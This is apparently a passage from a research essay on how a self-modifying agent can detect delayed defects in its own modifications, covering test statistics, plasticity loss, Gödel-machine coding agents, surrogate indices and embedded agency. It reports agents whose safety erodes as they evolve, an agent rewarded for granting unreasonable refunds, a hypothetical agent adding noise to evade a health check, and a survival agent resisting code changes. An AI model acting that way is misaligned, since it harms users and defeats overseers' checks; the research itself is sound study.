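Each tenfold increase in test length catches another sixth of the defects, so the last 900,000 steps of a million-step test catch no more defects than the nine steps from 1 to 10. If a defective modification has passed a 1,000-step test, its delay is as likely to be above 32,000 steps as below.

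These figures depend heavily on the assumed delays. The next table keeps the share of defective modifications at 10 per cent and changes only how long the defects take to appear.

| Delay of a defective modification | Chance of a defect after 1,000 clean steps | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 1 to 1,000,000 | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 1,000,000,000 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| Uniform, 1 to 1,000,000 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
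| Constant failure rate, average 10,000 | 9.1% | 0.0005% |
| Always 10,000 | 10% | 0% |

A run of 100,000 steps with no visible harm may be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless, depending on how long harms take to appear. The agent can't tell which from the run, because the two cases differ in what happens after it ends. It needs other evidence about delays, such as records of similar modifications that ran for much longer.

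The agent also needs a reason to believe that most modifications are sound. If all of them were defective, a test without failures would change only the date when the agent should expect the failure. Engineers who assess software for critical uses make a similar assumption. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse systems with two redundant components, one of which is so simple and thoroughly analysed that engineers can plausibly claim it has no faults. They call such a component "possibly perfect". In the example, the corresponding probability that a modification is sound is 90 per cent. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that much of the uncertainty about such claims comes from lack of knowledge, so expert judgement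 will remain important. An agent that assesses its own modifications would have to supply this judgement itself.

A small remaining risk also adds up if the agent keeps changing itself. Suppose it adopts 20 modifications, each after a test of 1,000 steps that found no defect, and their defects are independent. The chance that at least one is defective is about 66 per cent. With tests of 100,000 steps, it is still about 31 per cent. How the agent should respond to the remaining risk depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

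### Many short tests in place of a long one

A program is easy to copy, so an agent could run 1,000 copies of a modification for 1,000 steps each instead of one copy for a million. The two tests are equivalent if the modification has a constant failure rate, meaning that the chance of failure at each step doesn't depend on how long the copy has been running. If the rate is λ and the copies fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − λ)^1,000,000, which falls below 5 per cent once λ exceeds about 3 in a million. If no copy fails, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3 in a million per step.

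At the upper end of that range, the chance of failure is about 3 per cent over the next 10,000 steps and 95 per cent over the next million. So even when the method works, it gives little information about a period much longer than all the test runs combined.

Builders of life-critical systems have long faced the same limit. To show that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without failure, which would take a single copy about 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges that it is hard to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, had already judged many dependability requirements to be near or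 beyond the limit of the state of the art.

If the failure comes at a fixed age of 10,000 steps, all 1,000 copies pass, and so would a million copies. Between these extremes are failures that become more likely with age. A common model for them is the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to age t is

exp(−(t/c)ᵏ)

where c sets the time scale and k measures how strongly age matters. With k = 1, the failure rate is constant. To match the evidence from one clean run of length L, a tester needs (L/m)ᵏ clean runs of length m. Replacing a 10,000-step run with 1,000-step runs therefore takes 10 copies for k = 1, 100 for k = 2 and 10,000 for k = 4.

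The copies must also fail independently. With the same log-uniform delays and a 10 per cent chance that the modification is defective, ten clean runs of 1,000 steps reduce that chance to about 0.01 per cent if each copy of a defective modification draws its own delay. If the delay is written into the code, every copy has the same one, and the chance stays at 5.3 per cent however many copies run. A rare outside event can have the same effect. For example, if the failure occurs when a supplier changes its data format, copies that run during the same week will either all meet the change or all miss it.

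Each copy and its environment also need a fresh start. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that other agents have memories, which the tester may be unable to erase. A customer who has dealt with one copy of an assistant may treat the next copy differently, so 1,000 short trials with the same customers are not 1,000 repetitions of one experiment.

### Simulation and accelerated ageing

If a tester can't run enough copies, they can try a faster simulator. One that runs 1,000 times as fast as the real environment completes a million steps in the time the real environment takes to complete 1,000. It would expose a four-digit counter almost immediately, because the counter is part of the agent's own code and counts simulated steps as it would real ones.

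But a simulator can trigger only the failures whose causes it contains. Ordinary simulators place the agent outside its environment, so the agent's disk never fills up and no other program overwrites its memory. A failure tied to a calendar date won't occur unless the simulator also advances the clock that the modification reads. Kosoy raises this problem for spaceships and surgery, where training in simulation may be unreliable because "the simulation doesn't reflect all the intricacies of the physical world". Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations after they leave the laboratory.

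Suppose the simulator reproduces the causes of a share s of all defects, and that every delay is at most a million steps. After a clean simulated run of a million steps, the chance of a defect is

0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − s))

If the simulator covers half the causes, this is 5.3 per cent, the same as after a real test of 1,000 steps. The million simulated steps take as long as that real test, and their only advantage is that the two tests catch different defects and the agent could run both. To match a real test of 100,000 steps, the simulator would have to cover five sixths of the causes. Running it for longer wouldn't help, because the remaining defects can't occur in it.

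Estimating s is difficult. A tester can count how many past failures the simulator reproduces. This works if future failures resemble past ones, but a self-modifying agent may well produce new kinds of defects.

Accelerated ageing keeps the real system but speeds up whatever wears it out. Manufacturers of electronic parts use heat for this. If an agent's skill library slowly fills with outdated entries, a tester could load 10,000 steps' worth of skills at once and see whether the agent still finds the right ones. To test the counter, the tester could set it to 9,990 and wait. Both tests require the tester to know or suspect what ages, so someone who had never thought of the counter would have no reason to set it.

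The method can also miss real failures or produce false ones. In real use, skills accumulate while the tasks change, and the agent learns each new skill using older ones. A skill library loaded all at once lacks this history, so it may work well when one built up over time would not. A test that sends tasks 100 times as fast may overload a sound modification and cause a failure that would never happen in use.

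### Extrapolating beyond the test window

A tester might also try to infer later behaviour from the part already observed. According to a remark in the discussion of Kosoy's 2018 agenda, this is possible for analytic functions but not for programs in general. An analytic function, such as a polynomial, a sine or an exponential, can be described by a power series around every point. If two such functions agree on any interval, however short, they agree everywhere. A program can contain conditional branches, such as "if the counter exceeds 10,000, stop", so studying it on a bounded range is never enough to be sure what it does outside that range. The remark adds that analytic functions may help to explain why neural networks work, though ReLU, one of the most common building blocks of such networks, is not analytic. ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it contains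 a branch.

Modifications A and B bear out the second half of the remark, since a single branch separates them. The first half helps a tester less than it seems to. Exact knowledge of a function on a whole interval is much more than a test provides. A test gives one reward per step, and infinitely many analytic functions pass through any finite set of points. For example, the function

f(t) = 1.1 − (1.1/m!) × (t − 1)(t − 2)…(t − m)

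is a polynomial. At each of the steps 1 to m, one of the factors is 0, so f equals exactly 1.1. At step m + 1, the product equals m!, so f falls to 0. This gives the sound modification a twin without any branch, and no test of m steps can tell them apart.

Nor would continuous measurement be enough if the measurements contained any error. Suppose the reward falls along a smooth curve around step 10,000:

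r(t) = 1.1 / (1 + exp((t − 10,000)/w))

Here w sets how gradual the fall is, and the function is analytic for every positive w. With w = 100, the reward at step 1,000 is about 10⁻³⁹ below 1.1, a difference no instrument could detect.

In practice, extrapolation depends on a limit on how abruptly behaviour can change, and a tester has to get this limit from somewhere other than the test. Conditional branches can have limits too. If the tester knows that the only branch depends on a counter with at most three digits, a run of little more than 1,000 steps is long enough to show what the branch does, even though the program is not analytic. With w = 2,000 in the smooth curve, the reward falls from about 1.093 to 1.088 over the first 1,000 steps. A precise enough tester could measure that decline and treat it as an early sign of the collapse.

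## Early signs that a helpful change will later fail

A small decline in reward within the test window can warn of a later collapse, but quantities inside the agent may change sooner. Researchers have looked for such quantities mainly in neural networks that lose plasticity, meaning that they gradually become less able to learn. Training is a form of self-modification because each update changes the learner's own parameters, and the same updates that make a network better at its current task can reduce its plasticity.

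### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs, to show that neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn. They paired its 1,000 classes to make a long sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks don't get harder, so a falling score means the network is learning less well. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear classifier, and some did worse. With well-chosen settings, performance usually improved before it fell.

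In a second experiment, a network learned to recognize five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. More classes make the task harder, so the researchers compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The first network did better up to 40 classes, but by 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Although nothing in the environment changed, the robot's average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. Researchers typically run such experiments for 3 million steps, so they would usually stop at about the point where the harm begins. According to Dohare and colleagues, the agent forgot a good way of walking, and loss of plasticity kept it from learning one again.

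Algorithms other than PPO are also affected. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already reported that DQN and Rainbow, which learn the values of actions, can lose the ability to learn when their tasks keep changing.

The closest match to the numerical example is a deliberate change to the learning rule. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 handwritten-digit recognition tasks, scrambling the pixels in a new way for each task. Some networks used online normalization, which rescales the output of each hidden layer during training. These networks were more accurate than those without it at first, but less accurate later. An agent that compared the two versions on the first few tasks would have adopted online normalization.

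### What changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues tracked three quantities as their networks lost plasticity.

One early sign is the share of inactive units in the network. A ReLU unit that outputs 0 for every input is called dead, because no gradient flows back through it and its incoming weights stop changing. In one study, researchers counted dead units before each task by running 2,000 sample images through the network. In one setting, up to 25 per cent of the units were dead after 800 tasks. Other researchers count dormant units, which are nearly inactive. A unit is dormant if its average activation, divided by the average for its layer, is below a threshold.

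Another is the size of the weights, measured as the average of their absolute values. *SingularClip* (2026) gives one reason why large weights slow learning. In some networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant c leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by c. The paper therefore defines an effective learning rate

α/‖θ‖

where α is the learning rate that the designer set and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. Training tends to make the weights grow, so the effective learning rate shrinks until learning stalls.

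The third quantity, effective rank, measures how varied a layer's outputs are. The tester runs a sample of inputs through the layer, puts the outputs in a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how strongly the outputs extend in each of several independent directions. If pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

With four equal singular values, the effective rank is 4. If one value makes up 97 per cent of the total and the other three make up 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the layer does little more than a single unit could.

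Besides these three candidates, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists activation functions that have become nearly linear and a loss that changes sharply when the weights move slightly.

A useful early sign has to change before performance does. In the digit experiments, the three quantities worsened at the same time as the ability to learn, so they gave little advance warning. *AltNet* (2025) provides better evidence of early signs. In agents trained with SAC, another common algorithm, the share of dormant units rose and the variety of the outputs fell even when performance initially looked stable.

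There is also some evidence that these quantities help cause the problem. Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the least-used units to random starting values. This method kept nearly all units alive, stopped the weights from growing and preserved the network's ability to learn.

Other methods did not fit the pattern. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, had much the same readings as ordinary networks but lost more plasticity. Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds noise to them, produced a lower effective rank than ordinary training but almost completely prevented plasticity loss.

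The early signs were more misleading for online normalization. On the early tasks, networks that used it had fewer dead units and a higher effective rank than ordinary networks, but they later did worse on both measures. An agent that checked these signs during a short test would have had even more reason to adopt the change.

### How well the signs predict later learning

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, tested whether several signs could predict how well a network would learn a new task. They saved copies of networks at many points during training, gave each copy a new task, and measured the share of its error that it eliminated in a fixed number of training steps. For every pair of copies, they checked whether each sign correctly predicted which one would learn better. The table shows how often each sign was correct for learning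 over 100 steps on two problems, recognizing digits with scrambled pixels and predicting a number from slowly changing inputs.

| Sign | Slowly changing inputs | Scrambled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| Rank of the loss's curvature | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.9% | 39.1% |

On the digits, the share of active units was right less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. However, the scoring counts ties as errors, which lowers this measure's score because it often gives two networks the same value.

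Optimization readiness is the researchers' own measure. It multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its reliability:

(‖g‖²/L) × (‖g‖²/E‖ĝ‖²)

Here L is the network's current loss on the task, g is the gradient over the whole task, and ĝ is the gradient from a small random batch. The product is low if the gradient is small or if the noise is much larger than the gradient. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues prove that this measure sets a lower limit on the improvement from one training step if the learning rate is small enough and the loss is smooth enough.

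They also prove that a high effective rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn. Suppose that a layer has equally strong, independent responses to 98 of 100 possible inputs and outputs 0 for the other two, so its effective rank is 98. Suppose that all the weights from this layer to the network's output are 0. A new task then requires an output of +1 for one of those two inputs, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The network outputs 0 for everything, so its only errors are on the two inputs that produce no response in the layer. The gradient is therefore 0, and training never changes the network. A sufficiently wide network with random weights would very probably learn almost the whole task in one step.

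Optimization readiness avoids this mistake because it uses the new task's labels. But an agent can compute it only if it has examples of the tasks it will face later. It also measures how well the network can learn now, which may poorly predict how well it will learn much later. In the experiments, the ability to learn rose quickly early in training before its long decline, so a reading taken during the rise would have given no warning of the decline. The experiments used only supervised learning, and the researchers leave reinforcement learning to future work.

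*PRIME* (2026) found similar problems in a reinforcement learning system for drones that provide emergency communications. Two versions of its method had nearly the same share of dormant units, between 10 and 18 per cent, but in one of them reward dropped abruptly near step 2.5 million. A standard algorithm had up to 45 per cent of its units dormant, yet its effective rank was about 9 to 10, compared with 7 for the new method. The paper attributes this to noise from the dormant units, which made the outputs look more varied without improving the agent's behaviour.

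A count of dead units also depends on the inputs used to take it. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that this count fell in an experiment where the number of image classes grew from 5 to 100. It fell partly because the larger test set was more likely to include an image that activated a given unit. The researchers corrected for this by taking the same count in a network they reset. An agent could likewise compare its count with that of an unmodified copy.

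### Agents that rewrite their own code

These readings give no information about a modification that leaves the network's parameters unchanged. Many self-modifying agents consist of a fixed language model and a program around it, and edit only the program. For these agents, the usual early sign is a test score.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built such a system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It is a successor to the Gödel machine, but it relies on tests instead of proofs. It starts with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and implements it in a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if its score fell. The system is most likely to pick agents with high scores and few descendants as parents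 of further agents, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say they based their selection rule on the assumption that editing an agent's code is a programming task, so they expect a better programmer to be better at improving itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) relies on the score even more directly. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best-scoring agent makes the next modification.

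Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After a search finished, they compared each agent's predicted potential with the best score any of its descendants had achieved. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more test results.

| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
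|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine judge an agent by its own performance. That performance has a correlation of 0.44 with the performance of the agent's best descendant, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how well the best descendant does. A modification can therefore raise an agent's score and still lead to a line of agents that hardly improves.

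The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates clade-metaproductivity, where a clade is an agent and all its descendants. This is the expected score of the best agent that the search will eventually find in the clade. The system estimates it as the share of tasks passed across all tests of the clade's agents so far. Suppose one agent passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two descendants pass 20 and 22 of 60. Another agent passes 24 of 60, and its two descendants pass 30 and 36 of 60. The first clade passes 72 of 180 tasks (40 per cent) and the second passes 90 of 180 (50 per cent). The system would then be more likely to continue from the second agent, even though the first agent scored higher.

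To make the comparison fair, the researchers excluded the agent's own results and those of the branch containing its best descendant. The advantage is clear in three of the four columns but small in the unweighted SWE-bench figures. With 800 task attempts for each method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7 per cent of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, compared with 53.3 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks. The newer Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half the computing time.

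Clade-metaproductivity is an early sign only in a limited sense, because the agent must produce and test descendants before it can estimate this measure. The estimate in effect comes from a longer trial, run on copies and measured in generations. This suits the setting that Wang, Piękos and colleagues assume, where each test can start afresh and only the final agent's score counts. But if every descendant inherited a counter that failed after 10,000 steps, and each test lasted 1,000 steps, the tests would not detect the fault in any of them.

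### Safety lost while agents improve

A test score also misses losses in anything the test doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what they call misevolution, in which agents become less safe as they change their own parameters, memory, tools or workflows.

One coding agent learned from three rounds of SWE-bench problems by storing strategies in its memory. With these strategies, its refusal rate for harmful programming requests in a separate safety test fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. A rule that accepted the new memory because it improved SWE-bench results would not have detected this decline in safety. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to only 66.9 per cent.

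In another experiment, the agent's workflow caused the loss. An optimizer searched for the workflow that solved the most programming tasks and settled on one that produces three answers and combines them into one. When a request was harmful, the combining step could favour a more detailed and more dangerous answer, and refusals of such requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent.

Some of these losses gave more warning than others. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested the safety of language models every 10 steps during 200 steps of training on tasks the models had generated, and saw a gradual decline. An agent that tracked this measure could have noticed the trend and stopped training.

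Researchers simulated 100 rounds of conversations with a customer-service agent that had a growing memory, and tested it on 10 queries after every 10 rounds. Its safety stayed stable through round 50, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between those rounds and received a high rating for it, and so learned to associate refunds with high ratings. The best warning was a single new entry in the agent's memory. Extrapolating the safety results up to round 50 would not have predicted the collapse, though 10 queries are too few to rule out a small earlier decline.

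A tool that an agent writes for a harmless task can cause harm when the agent reuses it later. In 25 test cases, an agent first received a harmless request, such as unpacking an archive file, and could write a tool for it. The next request was similar but risky, such as unpacking an archive containing a file path designed to overwrite something outside the chosen folder. Across eight language models, the agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5 per cent of the time on average. In about half of these failures, the tool was flawed, even though it had been good enough for the first task. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Inspecting new tools before storing them could therefore prevent only about half of the failures.

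### When an early sign is valid

Companies that run online experiments face a similar problem when they want to know the long-run effect of a change after only a week or two. Statisticians call a short-run outcome that stands in for a later one a surrogate, and a surrogate index combines one or more surrogates into a prediction of the later outcome. To build the index, the analyst fits a formula to past cases in which both the short-run and long-run outcomes are known. In a new experiment, the analyst records the short-run outcomes with and without the change, applies the formula to both and compares the predictions.

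The simplest version, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an autosurrogate, uses the short-run effect on a metric to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric. In the numerical example, an autosurrogate would predict that the early gain of 0.1 per step will last.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states the conditions under which the method works. One is that the new experiment compares similar groups, as a randomized trial does. Another, surrogacy, requires that the change's whole long-run effect pass through the early signs, so that once those signs and the starting circumstances are known, knowing whether the change was made does not improve the prediction of the later outcome. Comparability requires that the relationship between signs and outcomes be the same in the new case as in the past cases.

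*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unobserved factor may affect both the early sign and the later outcome. The analyst then misjudges how strongly the sign influences the outcome, even if the change affects the outcome only through the sign. The result can be a surrogate paradox, in which, for example, a change increases customers' short-term engagement but reduces the number who stay.

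The method can work well when the conditions roughly hold. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, effect estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. By contrast, choosing a policy to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

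Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 experiments at Netflix. The index's predictions from 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as direct measurement at day 63 about 95 per cent of the time. The index identified between 65 and 79 per cent of the changes that were clearly beneficial at day 63. An agent checking for delayed harm would also need to know what share of harmful changes the index wrongly passes. It might also have to predict further ahead relative to the length of its test. Day 63 is 4.5 times as far away as day 14, while the failure in the example comes at 10 times the length of a 1,000-step test.

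Suppose an agent has records of 1,000 past modifications, of which 100 were defective. As in the earlier calculation with log-uniform delays, half of the defective ones fail within a 1,000-step test, leaving 900 sound modifications and 50 defective ones. During the test, the agent also measured whether the share of dormant units rose. A sound modification earns 1.1 per step in the long run, and a defective one earns 0.

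| Dormant units during the test | Sound | Defective | Chance of a defect | Expected long-run reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rose | 45 | 40 | 47% | 0.58 |
| Share did not rise | 855 | 10 | 1.2% | 1.09 |

After a clean test, but before checking the share of dormant units, the chance of a defect is 5.3 per cent. If that share has not risen, the chance falls to 1.2 per cent. Checking this sign can therefore reduce the risk more than running a test 100 times as long, since the chance of a defect after a clean test of 100,000 steps is 1.8 per cent. Because the unmodified agent earns 1 per step, an agent with a long horizon should adopt modifications when the share has not risen and refuse them when it has.

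Now the agent considers a modification that speeds up its code and contains a four-digit step counter. The change does not touch the network, so the share of dormant units stays the same. The index predicts a long-run reward of 1.09 per step, but the actual reward falls to 0 at step 10,001. The prediction fails because the counter affects later reward without affecting any unit in the network, which violates surrogacy. Measuring the dormant units more precisely, or adding effective rank and weight size to the index, would not help.

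Comparability can also fail, especially if the agent starts to select modifications for their effect on the sign. It might adopt a change that adds a little noise to dormant units, so that they no longer count as dormant but still contribute nothing. *PRIME* attributed its misleadingly high effective rank to similar noise. If all 50 defective modifications added such noise and none showed the sign, the chance of a defect after a clean reading would be about 5.5 per cent, slightly higher than without the sign, but the agent would still estimate 1.2 per cent from its records.

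A record of past modifications can show that a sign has usually worked, but the next modification could still cause harm in a way the sign doesn't detect. To check for this, the agent has to examine what the modification does.

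## Why the agent needs a detailed model of the modification

*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) describes an agent that tests modifications without examining them. When the agent finds a modification, it makes a copy of itself, has the copy adopt the modification, and records the copy's reward for 1,000 steps. If the copy earns more per step than the original did, the original adopts the modification too. In one test environment, the modifications are program files, and the agent recognizes each file only by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. The agent can tell from the hash whether it has seen a file before, but not what the file does.

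As Miles points out, this agent would accept a bomb that takes a million steps to go off. Miles finds it hard to conceive of an agent that would avoid the bomb "without any detailed map of its own brain and the modification". Miles makes this remark in a list of future work and doesn't argue for it, but a short argument supports most of it.

### From identical records to the mechanism

Modification B, which contains the counter, has the same record as the sound modification A for the first 10,000 steps. A general rule with only that record as input makes the same prediction for both modifications, so it is wrong about one of them. For example, the rule "changes that worked keep working" is wrong about B, and the rule "every change eventually fails" is wrong about A.

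A preference for simple explanations is a more sophisticated rule of this kind. Many theoretical agents give a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If the counter and the extra instruction take 20 bits, B starts with about a millionth of A's weight. A clean test of up to 10,000 steps leaves that ratio unchanged, so the agent's confidence in A comes entirely from its assumption that simple programs are more likely. That assumption can also favour the defect, because a counter that silently returns to 0 takes less code than one that detects and handles overflow.

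Early signs don't help either if the counter affects nothing the agent measures. But A and B differ in their code from the start, which is why they behave differently at step 10,001. To accept A and refuse B, the agent therefore needs information about how they work, either from its own examination or from someone else's. It doesn't need this information if it is willing to refuse both or can easily undo the harm.

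### What the model must contain

In Miles's framework, an agent's "brain" is a function that, at every step, returns an action and the brain for the next step. A test of reward measures the effect of the actions, but a delayed harm can develop in the sequence of brains long before it affects any action. A model of the modification therefore has to describe both the actions and the sequence of brains. The table lists what the model needs to cover for two modifications.

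| Part of the model | Speed-up with a four-digit counter | Skill library that nobody prunes |
|---|---|---|
| Changed component | Routine that chooses actions | Store in which the agent looks up skills |
| State it accumulates | Number of steps so far | Old and conflicting skills |
| Trigger of the harm | Count returns to 0 | Searches return obsolete skills |
| Effect on later learning and modifications | Tests timed by the counter may never end | New skills build on obsolete ones |

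The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent also uses the counter to time its tests of later modifications, and ends each test once the count has risen by 1,000. A test that starts at a count of 9,500 should end at 10,500, which a four-digit counter can't show. The counter returns to 0 after 9,999, so the count never gets more than 499 above 9,500. The test therefore never ends, and the agent never adopts another modification. This would happen even if the agent went on earning 1.1 per step, so a model that covered only reward wouldn't predict it.

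The model must also say how fast the state accumulates, which for the skill library depends on how the agent uses it.

### The counter in the Boeing 787

A directive from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published in the Federal Register (2015), describes a delayed failure of this kind in the Boeing 787. Each of the airplane's generator control units has an internal software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into failsafe mode. If the four units that serve the engine-mounted generators were all switched on at the same time, they would go into failsafe mode together, and the airplane would lose all its alternating-current power, even in mid-flight. The FAA warned that the crew could then lose control of the airplane.

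The directive doesn't give the counter's size or speed, but simple arithmetic suggests them. Programs often store whole numbers as signed 32-bit integers, which can't go above 2³¹ − 1. If such a counter rises by one every hundredth of a second, it overflows after

2³¹ / 100 = 21,474,836.48 seconds

21,474,836.48 / 86,400 = 248.55 days

This matches the directive's figure, but it doesn't prove that Boeing's supplier used this design, because an unsigned 32-bit counter that rises 200 times a second would overflow at the same moment.

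A six-month test would not have shown the fault, whether the testers ran one unit or a thousand. If nothing else in the unit depends on the counter, the unit would have worked as well on day 247 as on day 1. Someone reading the code could find the problem in an afternoon. They could get the counter's maximum value from the variable's declaration and divide it by the timer's speed to find the time until overflow. They would also have to find out which parts of the program use the counter. A signed counter typically jumps from 2,147,483,647 to −2,147,483,648, so a routine that subtracts an earlier time from the present one would get a huge negative number. If the program treats that as a fault and shuts down for safety, the overflow causes a loss of power.

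In the actual case, however, laboratory testing revealed the fault, according to the directive. A laboratory would have had to keep a unit running for more than eight months to see the fault, unless it suspected the counter and set it close to its limit. The people who wrote the software could read every line, and the fault still reached airplanes in service. Having the code is therefore not enough unless somebody also asks how long each variable can keep growing.

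Once the mechanism was known, the remedy was cheap. The FAA required airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, which takes about an hour and costs $85 in labour. An airline that missed one shutdown would still reach only 240 days, short of the 248 at which the control units fail. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required new software in all six of each airplane's control units, after which airlines could stop the shutdowns. Knowing only that the units fail after 248 days would not have been enough to choose the shutdowns as a remedy, because switching the power off briefly would not have fixed a worn part.

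### AIXI computes from outside the world

An agent can't examine a modification to itself in this way if its picture of the world leaves out its own program. AIXI's does. Wyeth and Hutter write each of its hypotheses about the environment as

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

This is the probability that the environment ν returns the percepts e, which are observations and rewards, when the agent takes the actions a. The actions come in from outside. A hypothesis therefore describes how the world responds to actions, but not how the agent comes to choose them. AIXI then values a history h by assuming that it will take the best action now and at every later step:

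V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | ha) [r + γV(hae)]

Here ξ is the weighted mixture of all the hypotheses, and r is the reward in e. After a harmful self-modification, the agent no longer takes the best action, so the maximum in this formula is wrong.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the error with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. An AIXI agent controlling the robot would keep sending it back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. This is the same mistake the Q-learning agent made when it kept drinking whisky. No amount of experience would correct AIXI's plan, because AIXI plans its future decisions and never predicts them.

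AIXI can still learn some things about its hardware. Wyeth argues that an approximation of AIXI that controls what its computer runs would learn which computations make the machine hot, since it can observe the heat. In the numerical example, an environment that gives a reward of 1.1 per step for 10,000 steps after a certain action and 0 from then on is computable, so AIXI has a hypothesis for it. But AIXI can't represent the failure as a change in its own choices, so it can't derive the failure from the code that will make those choices.

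An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied this repair in a very simple environment, where each reward equals the action just taken. They proved that, for some sequences of actions, the probability that the repaired agent assigns to the rewards it receives falls to 0. AIXI isn't computable, so its actions may follow no pattern that any of its hypotheses contains. It isn't known whether the agent would ever choose one of these sequences.

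A more sophisticated repair adds a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. This lets the agent include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they say that how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement is an open question.

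### Agents whose code is part of the environment

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), put the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. The agent's action includes the code it proposes to run next, and each observation includes the code c that will actually run. The agent values an action a after a history h as

v(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) [w u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

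where ρ is the probability of observation o, u is the agent's utility function, w is the weight of that step, and h′ is the history once the action and observation have been added. The important term is c(h′), the action that the new code would take. AIXI's formula has a maximum in this position. If the new code would stop working after 10,000 steps, this agent's calculation includes the failure, provided that the weights reach that far. It also judges the future by its present utility function, so it avoids the hedonistic agent's mistake of using the new one.

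This agent comes closest to having the map that Miles asks for, because it works directly from the code. But it needs an infinitely fast device outside the environment to run that code, so it would gain nothing from a speed-up and wouldn't have to choose between thinking about a modification and doing its work. It also has to learn what other things in the environment might write into its code, because it can't read those changes in advance.

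Ring and Orseau also consider a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its code is the original and 0 otherwise. This agent would refuse A as firmly as B. They argue that it will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, one action may cause the environment to delete the agent's code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action became harmless.

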